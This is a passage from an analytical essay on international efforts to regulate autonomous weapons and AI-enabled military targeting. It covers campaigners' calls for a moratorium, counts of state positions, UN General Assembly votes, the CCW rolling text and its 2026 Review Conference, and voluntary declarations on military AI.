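Ukraine stands to benefit from this finding, but wreckage is better evidence than an interview because others could examine it. The onboard computer suggests that the drone could process images itself, but proof that it chose its target would have to come from its software or flight data. The three people died because the drone crashed, apparently before it reached its target. So even if the investigators are right that the weapon was autonomous, it killed three bystanders by accident rather than selecting them as targets.

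### Iran and the call for a moratorium

By then Stop Killer Robots had widened its mandate to include AI-enabled targeting. Its director, van Rooijen, explained the change with the idea of a "pipeline of harm". The campaign argued that this pipeline begins when someone collects personal data without informed consent and ends with an autonomous weapon. Connolly had similarly compared civilian algorithms with weapons in 2022, but the new mandate was the campaign's decision.

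American forces used targeting software on a large scale in their air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They reportedly used Palantir's Maven Smart System with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions. Human Rights Watch notes that senior officials credited AI-enabled targeting with much of the campaign's speed and scale, while some critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian casualties.

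The United States and Israel reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first 48 hours, according to Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026). That is about one every 86 seconds. The signatories blamed AI for increasing the speed and scale of the attacks, but acknowledged that much about its exact role was unclear. The number does not show what AI contributed, because planners can prepare target lists long before a war begins.

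Human Rights Watch made a legal argument that applies however accurate the software is. The precautions attackers can feasibly take depend partly on how much time they have. The organisation argued that an army cannot choose a method that leaves too little time for checks and then use the lack of time as an excuse. This argument is strong where the army controls the pace, as it often does when it attacks a building, but weaker when a ship has only seconds to stop an incoming missile.

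In June 2026, Human Rights Watch joined Stop Killer Robots in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states stopped using unreliable or unlawfully gathered data, kept the speed and number of decisions within what users can handle, and made systems predictable and explainable. The two organisations also asked states to disclose immediately how their militaries use AI in attacks.

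JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* reports that more than 200 groups and advocates supported the separate statement that Amnesty published. They asked states to stop using AI tools in targeting, and argued that a "human in the loop" could not currently prevent the harm.

These calls go well beyond the treaty Connolly proposed in 2024. A moratorium would cover more of the software now in use, but armies could argue about what counts as "the basis" for a decision. Israel's military already says its systems only help analysts, so it could claim that each decision rests on an analyst's judgement. A ban on AI at every stage would remove that loophole, but it could take away tools that help spot civilians near a target. Disclosure might do more at first, because without it outsiders can't tell whether an analyst spent twenty seconds or an hour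 on a name.

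## State positions, the treaty talks and voluntary declarations

A ban or moratorium restrains only those armies whose governments accept it. Connolly's team therefore kept a public record, which it called the state positions monitor, of what each government had said about a treaty.

### How the team counted states

The monitor had 173 country profiles at the end of 2023. Stop Killer Robots explained that year that the team based them on votes in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, and on official statements made there, in the CCW talks and at other international meetings. The profiles therefore recorded governments' public positions, which may differ from what their armed forces were buying.

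Automated Decision Research's *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) summarises the views that governments sent to the UN Secretary-General and classes states by whether they support a treaty. The team recorded Argentina as supporting a treaty, Australia as not currently supporting one, and Canada as not yet having declared support. Canada had accepted that a treaty was an option but said it was unclear what legal gaps one would fill. The team also listed Bosnia and Herzegovina as undeclared, although it had called for clear "standards and regulations".

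These examples suggest that the team was fairly strict. It found that 47 of the 58 submissions from states and groups of states supported some kind of prohibition or regulation, but judged that only 35 clearly supported negotiating a binding treaty. Voting for a UN resolution evidently wasn't enough to count as support for a treaty either. In December 2023, 152 countries voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, but 16 months later the team counted only 129 in favour of a treaty, with 12 opposed and 54 undecided (*The Political Landscape*, 2025).

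By August 2026, 130 countries supported a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). That is two thirds of the world's countries, but only one more than in April 2025. Most governments willing to support a treaty had probably already said so.

Supporters do not all want the same treaty. Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* (2025) distinguishes governments that want to ban autonomous weapons from those that want to ban some uses and regulate others, and a simple count of supporters combines the two. Cuba wanted to prohibit making, owning and using fully autonomous weapons, and to regulate semi-autonomous ones, including drones. Bulgaria wanted a two-tier protocol to the CCW. China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" systems and agreeing a legal instrument on "acceptable" ones, which could prohibit many systems or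 very few, depending on how it defined "unacceptable".

Connolly's main proposal, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, had much less explicit support than a treaty did. Only 12 of the 58 submissions mentioned a need for such a ban. Other governments may have agreed without mentioning it, but the majority support for a treaty does not necessarily extend to the ban.

The count also gives Kiribati the same weight as the United States. It is good evidence of widespread demand for a treaty, but it can't show whether a treaty would cover the armies most likely to use these weapons. Landmines are a mixed precedent. Most countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines although the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and the ban made the mines far less acceptable. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, five European countries that border Russia decided to leave the treaty.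 A ban without the main military powers can change how most countries behave, but countries are most likely to leave it when they fear a neighbour that never joined.

### What governments agree on about human control

Some governments ask for "meaningful" human control, others for "sufficient" or "appropriate" control or involvement. In 2023, Stop Killer Robots' *Convergences in state positions on human control* compared these positions and found that they had much in common despite the different wording. It focused on three areas that could provide a technical basis for rules on control.

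This finding matters because a dispute over adjectives can hold up a negotiation for years. If two governments want users to understand a weapon and limit where it operates, they can write down those duties without agreeing on what to call them. Connolly took a similar approach in 2024, when she broke control down into rules on predictability, understanding and scope of use.

Governments can agree on what control involves and still disagree about whether the law requires it. Brazil told the Secretary-General that international humanitarian law contains "an implicit requirement for meaningful human control". Australia argued that the same law has no *express* requirement for a weapon to be subject to human control, and opposed proposals for such a standard. Both statements could be true, but Brazil wanted a treaty to spell the requirement out, while Australia wanted governments to work out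 how existing law applies before they considered a new one.

### Connolly's diagnosis of the Geneva talks

In *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Connolly argued that most states in the CCW talks wanted binding rules and that "a small group of highly militarised states" kept blocking them. Because the talks require consensus, these states could weaken reports and stop any move towards negotiation. She did not name them there. *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, names India, Russia and the United States as the most consistent opponents.

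She was just as critical of the mandate that governments gave the Group of Governmental Experts in November 2023, which was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudicing its nature". This meant the group could work on a text for three years without anyone agreeing that it should become law. Connolly called the mandate "weak and without ambition" and urged states to pursue every available route to negotiations. She saw the Assembly's resolution and a series of regional conferences as signs that many states wanted a more inclusive forum without the consensus rule.

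Connolly described the blocking as "continued abuse" of the consensus rule, which goes a little too far, because a state that uses its veto to avoid a treaty it doesn't want is using the rule as designed. There is also a serious argument for the rule. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so outvoting the United States or Russia would not impose any new duty on either. China told the Secretary-General that upholding consensus on international security matters was important.

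Some states that supported a treaty still wanted to negotiate it within the CCW in Geneva. Of the 58 submissions, 27 described the CCW as the preferable or appropriate forum. Chile wanted a binding treaty in the form of a CCW protocol. Argentina also considered the CCW appropriate but saw advantages in discussing the issue elsewhere, and Brazil wanted to explore "all avenues of negotiation".

The opponents have also changed. Stop Killer Robots (2020) listed eight countries as firmly opposed to negotiating a treaty: Australia, France, Israel, Russia, South Korea, Turkey, Britain and the United States. Five years later France, which has nuclear weapons and a large arms industry, joined a group of states, including Germany and Pakistan, that said they were ready to move towards negotiations. So some well-armed states can be persuaded, though France's readiness to negotiate does not commit it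 to every rule campaigners want.

In 2023 the team also addressed the Permanent Council of the Organization of American States, at Costa Rica's invitation. The published text, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the Permanent Council of the Organization of American States*, does not name the speaker, so it is best read as the campaign's position. The speaker said governments already accepted that AI could do serious harm in civilian life, citing a Dutch algorithm that wrongly flagged families for child welfare fraud, and argued that this should count as "validation" for concerns about military AI.

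The comparison supports the case for some regulation, but not for any particular rule. One of Connolly's main examples was the EU's AI Act, which exempts purely military systems. The exemption shows that governments can accept limits on civilian software and still refuse them for their armies. She also named LANIUS, an Israeli drone, as one of the systems of concern already in use. Its manufacturer, Elbit, claims it can tell combatants from non-combatants.

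### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly was the most obvious alternative to Geneva. According to the Arms Control Association's *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons*, its appeal was that a binding measure there would need a majority vote rather than consensus.

All UN members vote on a draft resolution in the First Committee and again in the full General Assembly. The totals differ because some delegations miss one of the votes or change their minds. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) records that the committee approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023. The resolution received 164 votes in favour in the committee and 152 in the full Assembly that December.

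In November 2025 the committee adopted the third annual resolution. Salisbury CND's *UNGA passes resolution on use of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), from a British peace group, links to a campaign announcement that gives the vote as 156 states in favour. According to Stop Killer Robots, 164 states supported the resolution in the December plenary vote. In October 2026 the committee adopted a fourth resolution, with 163 states in favour. Support was broad from the start and has not changed much. Between 2023 and 2025 it rose by 12 states in plenary votes but fell by 8 in committee votes, before recovering in the 2026 committee vote.

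A vote for these resolutions also committed a government to very little. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and report on them, and the United States voted for it while opposing a treaty. The second led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended, along with international organisations, campaigners, academics and companies. The third called on the CCW's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

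Connolly was therefore right that the Assembly gave the majority a place to be heard. But the majority had not yet used it to get around the veto, since they voted to encourage the Geneva talks instead of opening their own negotiations. Some governments may have doubted that a treaty without the main military powers was worth having, while others preferred the CCW.

### The rolling text and the Review Conference

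The 2023 mandate was more useful than Connolly had expected. From 2024 the Group of Governmental Experts, under its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, developed a "rolling text", an evolving draft of what an instrument on autonomous weapons might contain. This gave supporters of a treaty a specific text to negotiate from.

Stop Killer Robots' *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of this text. Three of them were only observers in the CCW. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined in November, bringing the total to 46, and by August 2026 it had passed 70.

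In the campaign's annual report for 2025, its director overstated this support, writing that "the majority of States" had expressed readiness to negotiate a treaty on the basis of the text, although the same report counted 46. Even 70 is well short of a majority of the world's countries. Of those 70 states, 66 were members of the CCW, a narrow majority of its 128 member states.

That narrow majority mattered because of a little-used procedure in Article 8 of the convention. A state can send a written proposal for a new protocol to the UN Secretary-General, who then asks every member for its view. If at least 65 agree, the Secretary-General convenes a negotiating conference, which any country may attend. Stop Killer Robots recommended this route if the Review Conference, the CCW's periodic high-level meeting, could not agree on a mandate in November 2026.

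Sixty-six members were ready to negotiate, one more than the proposal needed, so it would have failed if two had changed their minds. Some governments that wanted negotiations might also have been unwilling to force a conference on the United States and Russia. Winning the vote would only have secured a conference, whose participants would still have had to agree on a protocol. That protocol would have bound only the states that accepted it.

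In March, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that the 128 members would spend the months until September deciding whether to agree on the non-binding text. The campaign called on the Review Conference to go further and agree a one-year mandate to negotiate a legal instrument, and said that "nothing less" was acceptable.

Governments reached a deal on 21 November, a day after the conference was due to end. They agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draw up a text, but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the watered-down result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. A majority had favoured a binding agreement, according to AFP's *Countries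 open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

This closely fits Connolly's diagnosis. Most states wanted binding rules, a few powerful ones didn't, and the consensus rule let those few decide how far the agreement went. The 2023 mandate had left open whether the result would be law, and this was still unsettled three years later. The Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had wanted states to finish negotiating a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

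The outcome was also a little better than the harshest critics of the CCW had predicted. In 2025 a paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, argued that the CCW's members would never agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. They still have not agreed to negotiate a binding one, but they did agree on a deadline for a text, and the states that opposed binding rules are still in the talks. Whether the talks are worth two more years depends on whether those states are prepared to accept any real limits. If they aren't, the delay mainly benefits the companies and armies developing the weapons.

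The rolling text also falls short of what Connolly wanted. In August 2026 the campaign said that the text contained useful elements on human control but that governments had not dealt with weapons that target people. The talks could produce a binding treaty by 2028 that omits the ban central to her case.

### Voluntary declarations on military AI

Connolly argued against relying on voluntary rules. She wrote in 2024 that "industry cannot be left to self-regulate", and that powerful states should not be left to "distract the international community with non-binding principles and declarations".

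Connolly's point about industry has held up well. In February 2025 Google dropped a public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. This broke no law, because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when its interests change.

Connolly's point about governments is more debatable. The best-known voluntary text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department launched in February 2023. Governments that endorse it say they will review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee high-stakes uses, and train staff to understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. They also say they will test systems throughout their working lives and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, but not China or Russia.

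The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits called REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain. The first, in The Hague in 2023, ended with a Call to Action, and the second, in Seoul in 2024, with a Blueprint for Action. Both texts call for governments to use military AI responsibly and in line with international law. Stop Killer Robots (2026) objected that neither contained binding rules or recommended new ones. Before the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the campaign's head of policy, Elizabeth Minor, said that "unenforceable guidelines" were not enough.

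The main argument for voluntary declarations is that they can include militaries that would refuse a treaty. The United States wrote the Political Declaration, and both it and China endorsed the Call to Action in The Hague. Governments can also agree on them quickly and revise them as the technology changes. The declarations apply to military AI in general, including the software that recommends targets, which Connolly's proposed bans would not cover. An officer trained to resist automation bias might reject a bad recommendation from a system like Lavender.

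But the countries that matter most have not kept up their support. China did not endorse the Seoul blueprint, and neither China nor the United States endorsed the outcome of the summit in A Coruña. A text without legal force loses its main advantage over a treaty if the great powers will not sign it.

Connolly argued that voluntary texts distract from a treaty, but whether they do depends on the country. Endorsing the Political Declaration did not stop France and Germany from later joining the states ready to negotiate on the rolling text. The United States, however, appears to treat voluntary rules as an alternative to law. It launched the Declaration while resisting calls for a treaty, and CNA lists it among the countries whose opposition weakened the November 2026 agreement.

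Another weakness of the Declaration is that outsiders cannot check whether a government follows it. The United States used targeting software on a large scale against Iran three years after it launched the Declaration. Its staff may have had all the training and oversight required by the Declaration, or very little, and nobody has a right under the Declaration to find out.

A treaty would not solve this problem by itself, because an inspector could not tell from the outside of a drone whether its software waits for approval. But unlike the Declaration, a treaty would legally bind the governments that joined. They could write its rules into national law and military manuals, and courts could then try people who broke them.
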